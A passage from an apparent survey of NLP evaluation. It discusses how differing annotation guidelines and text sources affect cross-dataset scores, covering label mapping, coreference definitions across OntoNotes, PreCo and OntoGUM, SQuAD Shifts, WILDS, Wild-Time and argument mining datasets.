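Readers need to see the conversion scripts to judge a mapping, because a written description can be ambiguous. BOSS's code repository, *ood nlp*, includes them. In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues number SST's lowest band 1, then report dropping bands 1 and 3. Taken literally, this removes the most negative sentences and the neutral ones. They presumably numbered the bands from 0 when dropping them, which would mean they removed the second and fourth bands.

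However, scripts are hard to compare across hundreds of datasets. In *tasksource*, Sileo (2023) replaced most of them with short annotations that give the task type and the columns that hold the texts and labels. The annotation for SciTail, an inference dataset, contains only a task type and three column names. Sileo released annotations for more than 500 English tasks, and other researchers can read and reuse them without the accompanying software.

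Merging labels was one of the harder parts, because many datasets store them as numbers. One inference dataset might use 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction, while another swaps 0 and 2. If a researcher overlooks this and the labels are equally common, a perfect model scores 33%. Researchers can find such a mistake more easily when the annotation is open, but they can't tell from it whether two datasets define contradiction in the same way. When Sileo trained one model on all the tasks, he shared label weights between tasks with identical labels. SNLI and SICK could therefore share weights even though they define contradiction differently.

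DISRPT, a series of competitions in analysing how parts of a text relate to each other, faced a larger version of the problem. One sentence may give the cause of another or contrast with it, and linguists have several competing frameworks for labelling such relations. Progress in harmonising them has been slow, according to DISRPT's website (2025). Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) report adding 13 datasets and two frameworks that year in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*.

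*CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim, 2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that the 2025 competition introduced a single set of 17 relation labels for 39 datasets in 16 languages and six frameworks. A web page, *Unified Discourse Mapping*, shows which original labels went into each of the 17. With common labels, researchers can train models on some frameworks and test them on another. But renaming relations doesn't change which pairs of text segments the original annotators chose to label, so differences between frameworks can still affect the scores.

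### Rules, automatic mapping or new annotation

Re-annotation, or having people relabel the texts under the target guideline, is the most expensive alternative, but it can resolve cases that no label-to-label mapping can.

| Method | Main cost | What it loses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written mapping | Expert time for each new scheme | Fine distinctions, and exceptions within a label | Read the rules and relabel a sample |
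| Automatic mapping | Computing time for training and comparing models | The same, and labels that need more than one target | Compare with expert rules and relabel a sample |
| Re-annotation | People's time for every text | Little, if the guideline is clear | Have two people label the same texts |

A trained model can also do the relabelling. On the 210 tweets in *TransPOS*, BERTweet, trained on Tweebank's own labels, got 94.31% of Tweebank's tags right from the text alone, while the best direct mapping from ARK's tags got 88.31%. The paper's own system, which used both the text and the other scheme's tags, scored 94.26%, so the extra tags didn't help. The paper argues that a model can't learn much about how two schemes correspond if it never sees the same text labelled under both. Today's models are stronger than BERTweet, but the objection to using a model's labels as the answers in a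 test still applies.

Annotators often need to relabel only the doubtful cases. In the example with 100 entities, they would read only the 15 marked "miscellaneous" and decide which were events and which were products. If a dataset already has detailed grammatical annotation, rules can relabel each example instead, as in OntoGUM, a coreference dataset.

A sample can also show how accurate a mapping is. Hughes and colleagues proposed applying the mapping to text that people have tagged under both schemes and counting the differences. Suppose annotators relabel 200 randomly chosen entities under the target guideline and disagree with 20 of the mapped labels. The estimated mismatch is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The ceiling on scores is then about 90, so 85 would be only about five points below it.

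## Coreference: when datasets define the task differently

Label mapping works best when annotators marked the same things under different names, but coreference resolution has almost no labels to map. Annotators mark expressions in a text (mentions) and group those that refer to the same thing, and the rules for which expressions can be grouped differ between datasets. Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, examined how this affects scores on seven English datasets that earlier studies had used to test generalisation.

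They trained models on the three largest datasets. OntoNotes contains news, conversations, web pages and biblical text, annotated by experts. PreCo consists of English exams annotated by trained university students. Phrase Detectives contains Wikipedia articles, fiction and technical text, and players of an online game annotated its training portion. They used the other four datasets only for testing: OntoGUM (many genres), LitBank (English literature), ARRAU (news and conversations) and MMC (television transcripts).

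### What each dataset counts

The table shows how the three training datasets treat six kinds of expression. Square brackets mark the mentions in question.

| Expression | Example | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic noun | [Trees] need light. [Trees] also need water. | Linked only to a pronoun or definite phrase, or in headlines | Linked | Linked |
| Verb phrase | Sales [grew] in May. [The growth] surprised everyone. | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |
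| Appositive | [Abe], [the chef], waved. | Marked, but not as coreference | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| Copular predicate | [Abe] is [the chef]. | Not linked | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| Nested mention | [he [himself]] | Only the larger mention, if both have the same head word | Both mentions | Allowed, even inside names |
| Compound modifier | [Taiwan] authorities | Proper nouns only, with exceptions | Linked | No explicit rule |

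Each choice is defensible, since "the chef" in "Abe is the chef" arguably either refers to Abe or only describes him. A model that learned OntoNotes's rule won't link the two phrases, and will be marked as missing a link when it is scored on PreCo. PreCo's annotation guideline isn't public, so Porada and colleagues had to infer its definition of coreference from the dataset and the paper that introduced it.

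### Measurement modelling

To analyse this problem, they borrowed a framework from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain it using socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. Socioeconomic status is the construct, the thing a researcher wants to measure. Measuring it by income alone is one operationalisation, or way of turning the construct into numbers, and measuring it by income, education and occupation together is another. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes.

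Coreference is also a construct, and a dataset operationalises it through its guideline, annotators and scoring method. Two datasets can therefore differ because they measure the same construct in different ways or because they measure different constructs, and it can be hard to tell which. OntoNotes marks only the main verb of a verb phrase to help annotators agree, so this rule is part of how it operationalises coreference. Its rule on compound modifiers could be another practical aid, or it could be part of what its makers meant by coreference.

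*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines content validity as whether a measurement captures all relevant aspects of the construct. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) describes it as whether there is a coherent understanding of the construct. Coreference datasets have trouble meeting either standard because their makers disagree about what coreference includes.

Discriminant validity concerns whether a measurement also captures something it isn't meant to. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a test for depression, which should be distinguishable from a test for anxiety. If anxious people who aren't depressed get high scores, the test has poor discriminant validity. A cross-dataset coreference test is meant to measure how well a model copes with new text, but its score also depends on how closely the two datasets' annotation guidelines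 agree.

### Two gaps

Porada and colleagues define an aggregate generalisation gap and a gap for each type of coreference:

aggregate gap = |f(X) − f(X̂)|

type gap = |f(Xₜ) − f(X̂ₜ)|

Here f is the model's score, X is the test portion of the dataset the model was trained on, and X̂ is another dataset. The subscript t restricts each dataset to mentions of one type, such as generic nouns. If a guideline difference causes the drop, the types on which the guidelines differ should have a type gap much larger than the aggregate gap.

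Suppose a new dataset contains 100 coreference links, 30 of them between generic nouns, and the annotation guidelines for the model's training data exclude generics. A model that follows those guidelines without error will predict the other 70 links and nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 is 2 × 0.70 / 1.70, or about 0.82. If its F1 on its own test set was 1, the overall gap is 0.18, all of it due to the difference in guidelines.

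If we swap the two datasets, the model learns to link generics and predicts 100 links, 70 of which are in the answer key. Precision is 0.70, recall is 1 and F1 is again 0.82. We therefore need precision and recall, not just F1, to tell which guideline is broader.

Porada and colleagues use B³, a score based on groups of mentions instead of links. For each mention, B³ counts how many members the annotated group and the predicted group share. Dividing by the size of the annotated group gives recall, and dividing by the size of the predicted group gives precision. B³ then averages both over all mentions. If annotators group "Abe", "he" and "the chef" but a model groups only "Abe" and "he", recall for "Abe" is 2/3. A disagreement about copular predicates therefore also lowers the score for ordinary names and pronouns.

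The formulas have two limitations. A type gap can be computed only if both datasets contain examples of the type, and the training dataset in the invented example has no generic links. The absolute value also hides whether the score rose or fell. A model trained on Phrase Detectives scored 36.8 on that dataset's test portion and 47.3 on PreCo, so its aggregate gap is 10.5 points even though it did better on the unfamiliar dataset.

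### Results by type

Porada and colleagues mainly tested LingMess, training a separate model on each of the three datasets. They also tested LinkAppend, a much larger model already trained on OntoNotes. Both were among the best coreference models of their time but are now old. The table gives B³ F1 for two of the LingMess models.

| Mentions scored | Trained on OntoNotes, tested on OntoNotes | Trained on OntoNotes, tested on OntoGUM | Trained on OntoNotes, tested on PreCo | Trained on PreCo, tested on PreCo | Trained on PreCo, tested on OntoNotes |
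|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.5 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 52.9 |
| Generic | 54.1 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 70.5 | 14.0 |
| Compound | 81.0 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 77.1 | 23.9 |
| Nested | 55.6 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 55.9 | 3.6 |
| Copular | 50.0 | none | 0.8 | 63.7 | 0.8 |

When the OntoNotes model is tested on PreCo, the aggregate gap is 15.3 points, but the type gap is 42.1 points for generics and 76.0 for compound modifiers. In their appendix, Porada and colleagues also compare models with different training data on the same test set. On PreCo's test set, the PreCo model scores 12.1 points higher than the OntoNotes model overall and 44 to 72 points higher on the four types.

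These four types account for up to 34% of PreCo's mentions. Weighting each type's difference by its share of mentions gives a total of about 20 points, more than the PreCo model's 12.1-point lead. The total is rough, because F1 doesn't average this way and a mention can belong to two types, but it suggests that the four types explain most of the lead.

Precision and recall also suggest that the datasets define coreference differently. On OntoNotes, the PreCo model's recall for generics is 52.9, slightly above the OntoNotes model's 47.0, but its precision is only 8.1, compared with 63.8, because it links many generics that OntoNotes does not. Similarly, it predicts 1,158 mentions in copular structures, whereas OntoNotes has 12. One of these predictions links "Professor Zhou Hanhug" with "One of the two honorable guests in the studio", which is correct under PreCo's definition.

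The Phrase Detectives model provides better evidence, because it is weak overall. It scores lower than the OntoNotes model on all seven test sets, including its own (36.8 against 69.8). One possible reason is that game players annotated its training data while experts annotated the test portion. Yet on generics it beats the OntoNotes model on five of the seven test sets, for example by 40.2 to 7.3 on ARRAU. The two exceptions are OntoNotes and OntoGUM, which share a guideline. This pattern is hard to explain as the OntoNotes model performing poorly on new text.

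A learned rule can also carry over to very different text. The PreCo model scores 55.1 on copular mentions in MMC's television dialogue, not far below its 63.7 on exams, while the OntoNotes model scores 1.2.

However, a large gap in scores on one type of coreference doesn't prove that the datasets define it differently. OntoNotes and OntoGUM are meant to follow the same rules, yet the gaps between them are about 34 points for generics and compound modifiers. These scores are less certain because OntoGUM has only 169 generic and 64 compound mentions, but some types may also be harder to recognise in new text. Porada and colleagues say their results establish only correlations between scores and types of coreference.

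### OntoGUM: converting a corpus by rule

One remedy is to convert the test set to the training data's guidelines. *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) converted GUM, a corpus of 168 documents in 12 genres, to the OntoNotes guidelines. GUM's annotators had already marked everything that OntoNotes marks and more, so the conversion mostly required removing or adjusting annotations. GUM also includes manually checked grammatical analyses, which a program can use to decide what to change.

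The program removes links that OntoNotes excludes, such as those to copular predicates and those that treat an indefinite phrase as referring back to an earlier mention. It merges appositives into single mentions, shortens verb phrases to their main verb and removes most compound modifiers that aren't proper names. It then deletes mentions that no longer have a partner. This step has to come last because the earlier steps create such mentions. For example, if "Abe" was linked only to "the chef" in "Abe is the chef", removing that link leaves "Abe" without a partner.

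To check the result, three annotators, including one from the original OntoNotes project, annotated three documents from scratch under OntoNotes's guidelines. Their annotations agreed with the program's about as well as OntoNotes annotators agree with each other. After settling the disagreements, they found 8 conversion errors among 371 mentions, plus 2 errors that came from mistakes in GUM.

A model built on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on OntoGUM, which follows nearly the same guideline. These are CoNLL scores, the average of B³ and two other F1 measures. Errors in about 3% of the labels can't easily explain a 15-point drop, so new text must matter a good deal. An older system based on handwritten rules lost 18 points.

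The drop isn't always larger for genres that are less like OntoNotes. The SpanBERT model scored 73.3 on video blogs, which are quite unlike anything in OntoNotes, but only 60.6 on news, which makes up about 30% of OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that pronouns help, since they are usually easier to find and link than nouns. Two-thirds of the mentions in video blogs are pronouns, compared with a fifth in news. The model also received speakers' names for some genres, which makes pronouns such as "I" easier to resolve.

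Converting a dataset by rule can introduce new differences. Porada and colleagues found that OntoNotes-trained models linked "the bed" with "itself" in the phrase "the bed itself", which OntoGUM leaves unlinked. They suspect the cause is a conversion rule that removes links between a phrase and something inside it. Nested mentions make up 247 of the 19,764 mentions in OntoNotes's test set but only 2 of the 2,707 in OntoGUM's, where OntoNotes's rate would give about 34. This difference accounts for the score of zero on nested mentions, but it affects too few mentions to explain much of the overall drop.

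The method also requires the source dataset to contain every link that the target definition needs. A program can delete PreCo's copular links to match OntoNotes, but it can't add generic links to OntoNotes, because nobody recorded which generic mentions refer to the same thing.

### Other ways to separate text from definition

Reporting results by type needs no new annotation, although someone has to read both guidelines to choose the types. Organisers could instead test only on phenomena that all datasets include, but Porada and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear whether a dataset includes a phenomenon. Organisers can also leave out datasets that don't fit. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) describes a competition that omitted datasets covering only fictional characters, because including them would have required substantial changes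 to the evaluation. As a result, the competition lost some long literary texts.

Another approach is to score separately whether a model finds the right mentions and whether it groups them correctly. Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026) did this in *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, testing versions of the coreference model Maverick trained on OntoNotes, LitBank and PreCo. LitBank's guideline covers only six entity types, and 83% of its mentions refer to people.

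On LitBank's test set, the OntoNotes version scored 0.48 for finding mentions and the LitBank version 0.78. When the researchers supplied the correct mentions, both scored 0.53 for linking them. The LitBank version's advantage came from identifying the expressions that LitBank annotates as mentions, at least by this measure, which averages scores across semantic categories and so gives rare categories as much weight as the category for people. On PreCo, the OntoNotes version was also worse at linking (0.57 against 0.82), as expected when the guidelines differ on which mentions to link.

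Gatti and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the annotation but not the text. They had GPT-5.1 write three stories of about 2,000 words each in the style of LitBank, then annotated them by hand twice, once under LitBank's restrictions, which gave about 125 mentions, and once without restrictions on type, which gave about 600. They added each version to LitBank's training data and tested the resulting models on the other two datasets.

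| Training data | CoNLL score on PreCo | CoNLL score on OntoNotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBank | 45.5 | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| LitBank and stories, restricted annotation | 44.7 | 51.9 | 48.3 |
| LitBank and stories, unrestricted annotation | 49.7 | 52.5 | 51.1 |

The stories made almost no difference, but annotating them more broadly raised the average by 2.8 points. Most of the gain was on PreCo, whose definition is the broadest of the three. This result is stronger evidence than a comparison between existing datasets, because the two augmented models were trained on the same text. The experiment was small, though, and the 0.6-point gain on OntoNotes could easily be chance.

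### What Porada's thesis adds

Porada's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, includes the seven-dataset study, with the same results, alongside new comparisons. It describes the competing definitions as a problem of content validity and the link between scores and definitions as a problem of discriminant validity. It also concludes more directly that a model may score poorly on another dataset because it still applies the definition it was trained on.

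One of the thesis's experiments avoids most of the disagreement by testing only pronouns. Each question offers two candidates, and the pronoun refers to exactly one of them, so guessing gets half the questions right. Maverick, trained on OntoNotes, got 94% right on PreCo and 90% on OntoGUM. This task is much easier than finding and grouping every mention, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. But they show that an OntoNotes model can handle PreCo's text well when the two datasets' guidelines lead to the same answer.

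The same experiment compared Maverick with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from 2024 that has since been superseded. Llama, given 32 examples in its prompt, scored 88% on PreCo and 84% on OntoGUM, lower than Maverick on both. But Llama scored higher on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences invented to require common sense, with 82% to Maverick's 71%. Porada treats this as a failure of convergent validity, the requirement that different measurements of the same construct agree.

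A smaller example comes from the seven-dataset study, where LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on four of five outside test sets but lost on LitBank, 64.3 to 65.5. LingMess tends to predict fewer mentions, which may help on LitBank because it annotates fewer kinds of things.

The thesis also applies discriminant validity to progress on OntoNotes. Newer coreference systems usually came with newer pretrained models, so their higher scores could reflect either. Porada and Zou gave four designs the same pretrained model, DeBERTa-large, and tuned them over the same range of settings. The oldest and newest designs had differed by more than four points as originally built, but now scored 81.2 and 81.7 on OntoNotes. The oldest scored highest on OntoGUM, at 66.9. All four lost 14 to 15 points between OntoNotes and OntoGUM, about as much as the SpanBERT model had in 2021. The two datasets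 follow nearly the same guideline, and neither the newer designs nor the stronger pretrained model had narrowed the gap between them.

### Users have definitions too

A company using a coreference system may not care why the system misses a link. If its staff expect a search for Abe to find "the chef", a system that doesn't link the two has failed, whatever annotation guidelines its training data followed. By this reasoning, researchers shouldn't subtract the effect of differing definitions from a score, because deployed systems have to handle their users' definitions as well as their texts.

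This is right if the test set follows the users' definition. In the invented example, users who want generic links will get an F1 of 0.82, and the missing links make the system less useful to them whatever the cause. But users who don't want generic links will get an F1 of 1 from the same model, so the benchmark's 0.82 would be too pessimistic. A company that collects facts about people might want copular predicates but not generics, and none of the three training datasets offers that combination. A drop in score between two of them would be little evidence of how well the system would serve that company. Argument mining has the same problem, because its datasets differ on what counts as an argument.

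The right fix also depends on the cause of the drop. A developer could link "Abe" to "the chef" with a rule for sentences of the form "X is Y", or add a few training documents annotated the way the users want. Neither would help much if the model performs poorly on long medical reports. To find the cause, the company could annotate a small sample of its own documents and score the system on each type of coreference. Very low recall on one type, with good results on the others, would suggest that the system learned a different definition. Errors across all types would suggest that the unfamiliar text is the problem.

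## Same annotation rules, new text: SQuAD Shifts, WILDS and Wild-Time

OntoGUM separates the effects of new text from those of new annotation rules by converting a finished dataset. Researchers can also keep the rules the same from the start by annotating texts from several sources with one procedure. Dividing one large dataset by the author, subject or date of its texts takes less work.

### SQuAD Shifts: one procedure, four sources

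In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's procedure on Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The resulting test sets are called SQuAD Shifts. Earlier comparisons between question-answering datasets, including MRQA, were hard to interpret because the datasets differed in question writers, instructions and interfaces as well as texts.

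SQuAD's creators gave Miller and colleagues their original code. The team sampled passages that matched the lengths of SQuAD's, then hired crowdworkers with the same qualifications and gave them the same instructions, interface, time limit and pay (adjusted for inflation). For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered the same questions. Each of the four sets has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

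The new Wikipedia set is a control. Its articles come from the same list as SQuAD's, in versions from about the same date, but none of them appear in SQuAD's public data. A drop on this set would therefore have little to do with a new kind of text. It could come from small changes in the procedure, or from developers having tuned their models to SQuAD's test set over years of competition. Miller and colleagues divide a change in score into three parts:

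total drop = effect of tuning to the old test set + effect of the new source + sampling error

The SQuAD Shifts paper tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, all now out of date. On new Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 F1 points on average (sampling error was about ±0.6), so tuning to the original test set had little effect on scores. The much larger drops on the other sets must therefore come mainly from the change in text source. The table gives the drops in F1 from SQuAD's original test set, on which people scored 95.1 and BERT-Large 92.7.

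| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| BERT-Large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Average of all models | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

BERT-Large scored 10.0 points lower on Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia passages, while people scored only 0.3 points lower. Noisy labels can't explain that difference, because they would lower human scores too. The human baseline is also fairer than the one in GLUE-X. The researchers served as the participants, and they first answered 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the official ones, which gave them a chance to learn SQuAD's conventions.

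Another possible explanation is that Reddit and Amazon have more questions of the types that models answer less accurately. To test this, Miller and colleagues reweighted each model's SQuAD score on each question type by how common that type was in the new set. For example, suppose a model scores 90 on questions whose answer is a number and 80 on the rest. If number questions fall from half of the set to a fifth, its expected score falls from 85 to 82.

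On Reddit, the mix of answer types predicted a drop of only 2 to 3 points, but the average drop was 14.0 points. Questions that required world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage made up 20.3% of a Reddit sample and 8.3% of a SQuAD sample, but reweighting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop. Reweighting assumes that questions of one type are equally hard in every source, so it can't rule out differences in difficulty within a type. It remained unclear why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder for models than the New York Times.

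SQuAD scores predicted scores on the new sets well, explaining between 89% and 99% of the variation among models, compared with 73% on an adversarial version of SQuAD with distracting sentences. Better models also tended to have smaller gaps. BiDAF, an older model, lost 21.0 points on Amazon, while XLNet-123 lost 9.2. The original XLNet was one exception. It ranked first on both SQuAD and the new Wikipedia set, but on the New York Times set its F1 fell by nearly 10 points and its share of exact matches by 40. It must often have found roughly the right words but returned the wrong span. Differences in punctuation characters did not explain this.

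More varied training data helped some models. Delphi, an MRQA entry trained on six datasets, beat every model trained only on SQuAD on the Reddit and Amazon tests but still scored well below people. Many other MRQA entries gained little or nothing from it.

### Comparing SQuAD Shifts with other datasets

Yuan and colleagues considered SQuAD Shifts for BOSS and rejected it as too easy. Their selection experiment is still useful because it tested the same model, T5 fine-tuned on SQuAD, on datasets that other teams had built in different ways.

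| Test set | Main differences from SQuAD | Average passage length (words) | F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | None | 124 | 93.14 | |
| SQuAD Shifts | Source of the passages | 139 | 89.02 | 4.1 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles, different way of writing questions | 493 | 63.77 | 29.4 |
| AdvQA | Questions meant to fool models | 115 | 51.19 | 42.0 |
| SearchQA | Quiz clues, web snippets | 643 | 37.47 | 55.7 |

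Judging by the number of examples, Yuan and colleagues probably combined the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets and left out the new Wikipedia one. If so, the 4.1-point drop was measured only on unfamiliar kinds of text. Human scores fell by an average of 2.0 points on those three sets.

The drops on the other datasets are 7 to 14 times as large. NewsQA is the most informative comparison because it consists of news articles, like the New York Times set, on which BERT-Large lost only 2.1 points. AdvQA has new questions about SQuAD's own passages, so unfamiliar passages can't explain its 42-point drop. The largest gaps in this experiment therefore seem to come mostly from how people wrote the questions and chose the answers.

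This isn't proof, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. NewsQA's passages are about four times as long as SQuAD's, which gives a model more wrong spans to choose from. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the same model scored 73.15 on TriviaQA, whose passages are longer still. NewsQA is also harder for people. Miller and colleagues put the gap in human F1 between NewsQA and SQuAD at 10 points, about a third of T5's drop. AdvQA is hard by design, and BOSS selected all three datasets partly for their low scores. But the model's score fell by 19.1 points even on HotpotQA, the easiest of the differently built candidates.

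A stronger test would cross the two factors by having one group of workers write SQuAD-style questions about NewsQA's articles and another write NewsQA-style questions about SQuAD's passages. Even then, a drop caused by the questions wouldn't necessarily come from incompatible labels. If a question is harder but its answer is also correct under SQuAD's rules, a model that gets it wrong has made a real error.

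### WILDS: unseen reviewers and the worst group

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted ten datasets to test models under changes that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or a new camera. Most contain images or scientific data, but one consists of Amazon reviews and another of comments on news sites. Each text task takes all its labels from one existing dataset.

In the Amazon task, a model reads a review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. The training data has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the main test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. The score is accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which is roughly the tenth-lowest accuracy among 100 reviewers. Like a score on the worst dataset, it shows failures that an average can hide.

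Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and calculated what the 10th percentile would be if reviewers differed only by chance.

| Reviews tested | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| New reviews by people in the training data | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| Reviews by unseen people | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Unseen people, if they differed only by chance | 71.9 | 65.4 |

WILDS reports a generalisation gap of 18.1 points for this task, between an average accuracy of 71.9% and a 10th-percentile accuracy of 53.8%, both for unseen reviewers. Moving from familiar to unseen reviewers lowered average accuracy by only 2.8 points and 10th-percentile accuracy by 3.5. Chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points, because 75 reviews give only a rough estimate of accuracy for one reviewer. The other 11.6 points reflect real differences between reviewers.

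Some of those differences may be in the labels. In one WILDS example, a reviewer says that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly but gives them five stars. Another reviewer might give three stars for the same complaint. The labelling procedure is the same throughout, since reviewers choose their own ratings, but their standards differ. P(y|x) can therefore change from one reviewer to the next, and no model could predict both ratings from the text alone.

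The comments task uses Civil Comments, BOSS's training dataset for toxicity. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and their majority vote decided whether it was labelled toxic. For each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention it into toxic and non-toxic. This gives 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups depend on whom a comment mentions, so the score doesn't show how well a model handles comments written by people with those identities.

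DistilBERT's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. WILDS lists the worst-group figure as out-of-distribution, but all the groups also appear in the training data, and their labels come from the same procedure. The 36.2-point gap is therefore a difference within one test set.

Much of the gap between the average and worst-group scores comes from label frequencies. Toxic comments are a minority in the training data, and the model often misses them. When Koh and colleagues trained it on equal proportions of toxic and non-toxic comments, the worst-group score rose to 69.2% and the average fell to 89.8%, which reduced the gap to 20.6 points.

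A shortcut probably explains part of what remains. Another model trained to balance its performance on the two labels flagged as toxic about 7% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Christians and 28% of those that mentioned Black people. However, annotators may also disagree more often about some groups, and the lowest of 16 scores tends to be low partly by chance. Across training runs, the original model's worst-group score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for its average score.

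### Keeping the test set fixed

Even when all reviews are annotated by the same procedure, reviews of some products may be harder to classify than others. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data where possible, to measure the target drop instead of the generalisation gap.

Koh and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, electronics, and home and kitchen products. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, a generalisation gap of 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same clothing test set, so training on other categories lowered the score by 7.8 points. The small gap hid this loss because clothing reviews were easier to classify. The first model scored 76.8% on pet supplies, higher than on the categories it was trained on but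 2.0 points below a model trained on reviews of pet supplies.

The loss was smaller or absent for most other categories. Training on four categories generally gave slightly better results on new categories than training on the same number of reviews from books alone.

### Splits by date

Koh and colleagues also trained BERT on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. In each test year, it scored at most 1.1 points below a model trained on the later period. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, the largest gap was about 3 points. They left both splits out of WILDS because they required a substantial drop in performance, but published the results in an appendix.

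*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a suite of five datasets, all split by date. Two of them contain ordinary text. In one, a model sorts HuffPost headlines into 11 news categories, with 2015 as the dividing year. In the other, it uses a research paper's title to predict which of 172 subject categories the paper belongs to. This dataset contains about two million papers posted to the arXiv repository between 2007 and 2022.

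The main test trains a model on data up to a fixed date, measures its accuracy in each later period, and reports the average and the worst. For example, accuracies of 80%, 76% and 66% in three later years give an average of 74% and a worst of 66%. A second test imitates a regularly updated system by training the model on each period in turn and, after each one, testing it only on the next few periods.

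Yao and colleagues report that performance fell by an average of 20% between the training period and later data, and none of the 13 training methods they tried closed the gap. The average also covers school portraits, satellite images and hospital records, so it isn't an estimate for text. It also doesn't show how much performance usually declines with time, because Wild-Time, like WILDS, includes only datasets with a substantial drop. Datasets with small losses, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, would not have qualified.

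Labels can change with time too. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was once a popular phrase in computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. Suppose two papers about such attacks have nearly identical titles, but the older is labelled security and the newer, published years later, machine learning. A model trained on the older papers would misclassify the newer one, even though it contains no unfamiliar words. Splitting the data by date doesn't separate this kind of error from errors caused by new topics or vocabulary.

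Dates are also useful for testing large language models, which may have been pretrained on older test sets. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues considered a shift in time the only confirmed distribution shift for such models, and called for tests on data released after the models' training data ends.

### Cleaner comparisons and actual use

Suites with a fixed procedure make it easier to find the cause of a drop, but they cover fewer of the changes a deployed system will encounter. Everyone who wrote a question for SQuAD Shifts had just read the passage containing the answer, unlike most people using a search engine. The T5 model from BOSS's selection experiment scored 64.54 on the Google queries in Natural Questions, far below its 89.02 on SQuAD Shifts. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but a company building a search tool would learn more from the lower score. Cross-dataset suites are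 more likely to include such changes, but they mix them with differences in annotation.

The choice of what to score also matters, because an average over the whole text can understate the loss where users most need help. WILDS includes a code-completion task, in which a model predicts the next piece of a program. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hellendoorn and others, which found that developers mainly use completion for the names of classes and methods. Accuracy on those names was 7.5 points lower in unfamiliar software projects than in familiar ones, compared with a drop of only 4.9 points over all the code, including punctuation and keywords.

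None of the three suites compares a model's test scores with its error rate in a working product. Yao and colleagues mention one case where this check was possible, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the actual number. Official flu figures eventually revealed the error. Most text classifiers have no outside record to compare against, so their operators have to label a sample of recent text to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

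## Argument mining: seventeen datasets tested against each other

Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments and their parts in text. Its most basic task is deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. SQuAD Shifts reused one annotation procedure, but teams in argument mining have defined arguments in different ways. In *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (2017), Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues compared six datasets and found quite different treatments of claims, the central part of an argument.

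In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained models on each of 17 English datasets and tested them on all the others. They concluded that state-of-the-art models "learn datasets, not arguments".

### From 52 datasets to 17

Feger and colleagues started with 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024, and removed 35 of them.

| Requirement | Removed | Example |
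|---|---|---|
| Labels apply to sentences, or can be converted to sentence labels | 3 | IAC, online debates |
| Labels separate arguments from other sentences | 13 | BIOARG, scientific articles |
| Others can reproduce the data | 3 | DEMOSTHENES, court decisions |
| Not a version of another dataset in the collection | 5 | AAE, an earlier version of the essay dataset PE |
| At least 850 sentences with each label | 11 | AMPERE, peer reviews with only 242 non-arguments |

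These requirements removed all four legal datasets and both sets of peer reviews, so the results provide little evidence about those kinds of text. Working with single sentences also excludes context. In "Leave the building. The alarm is ringing", the conclusion and the reason are in different sentences, and the model receives only one at a time.

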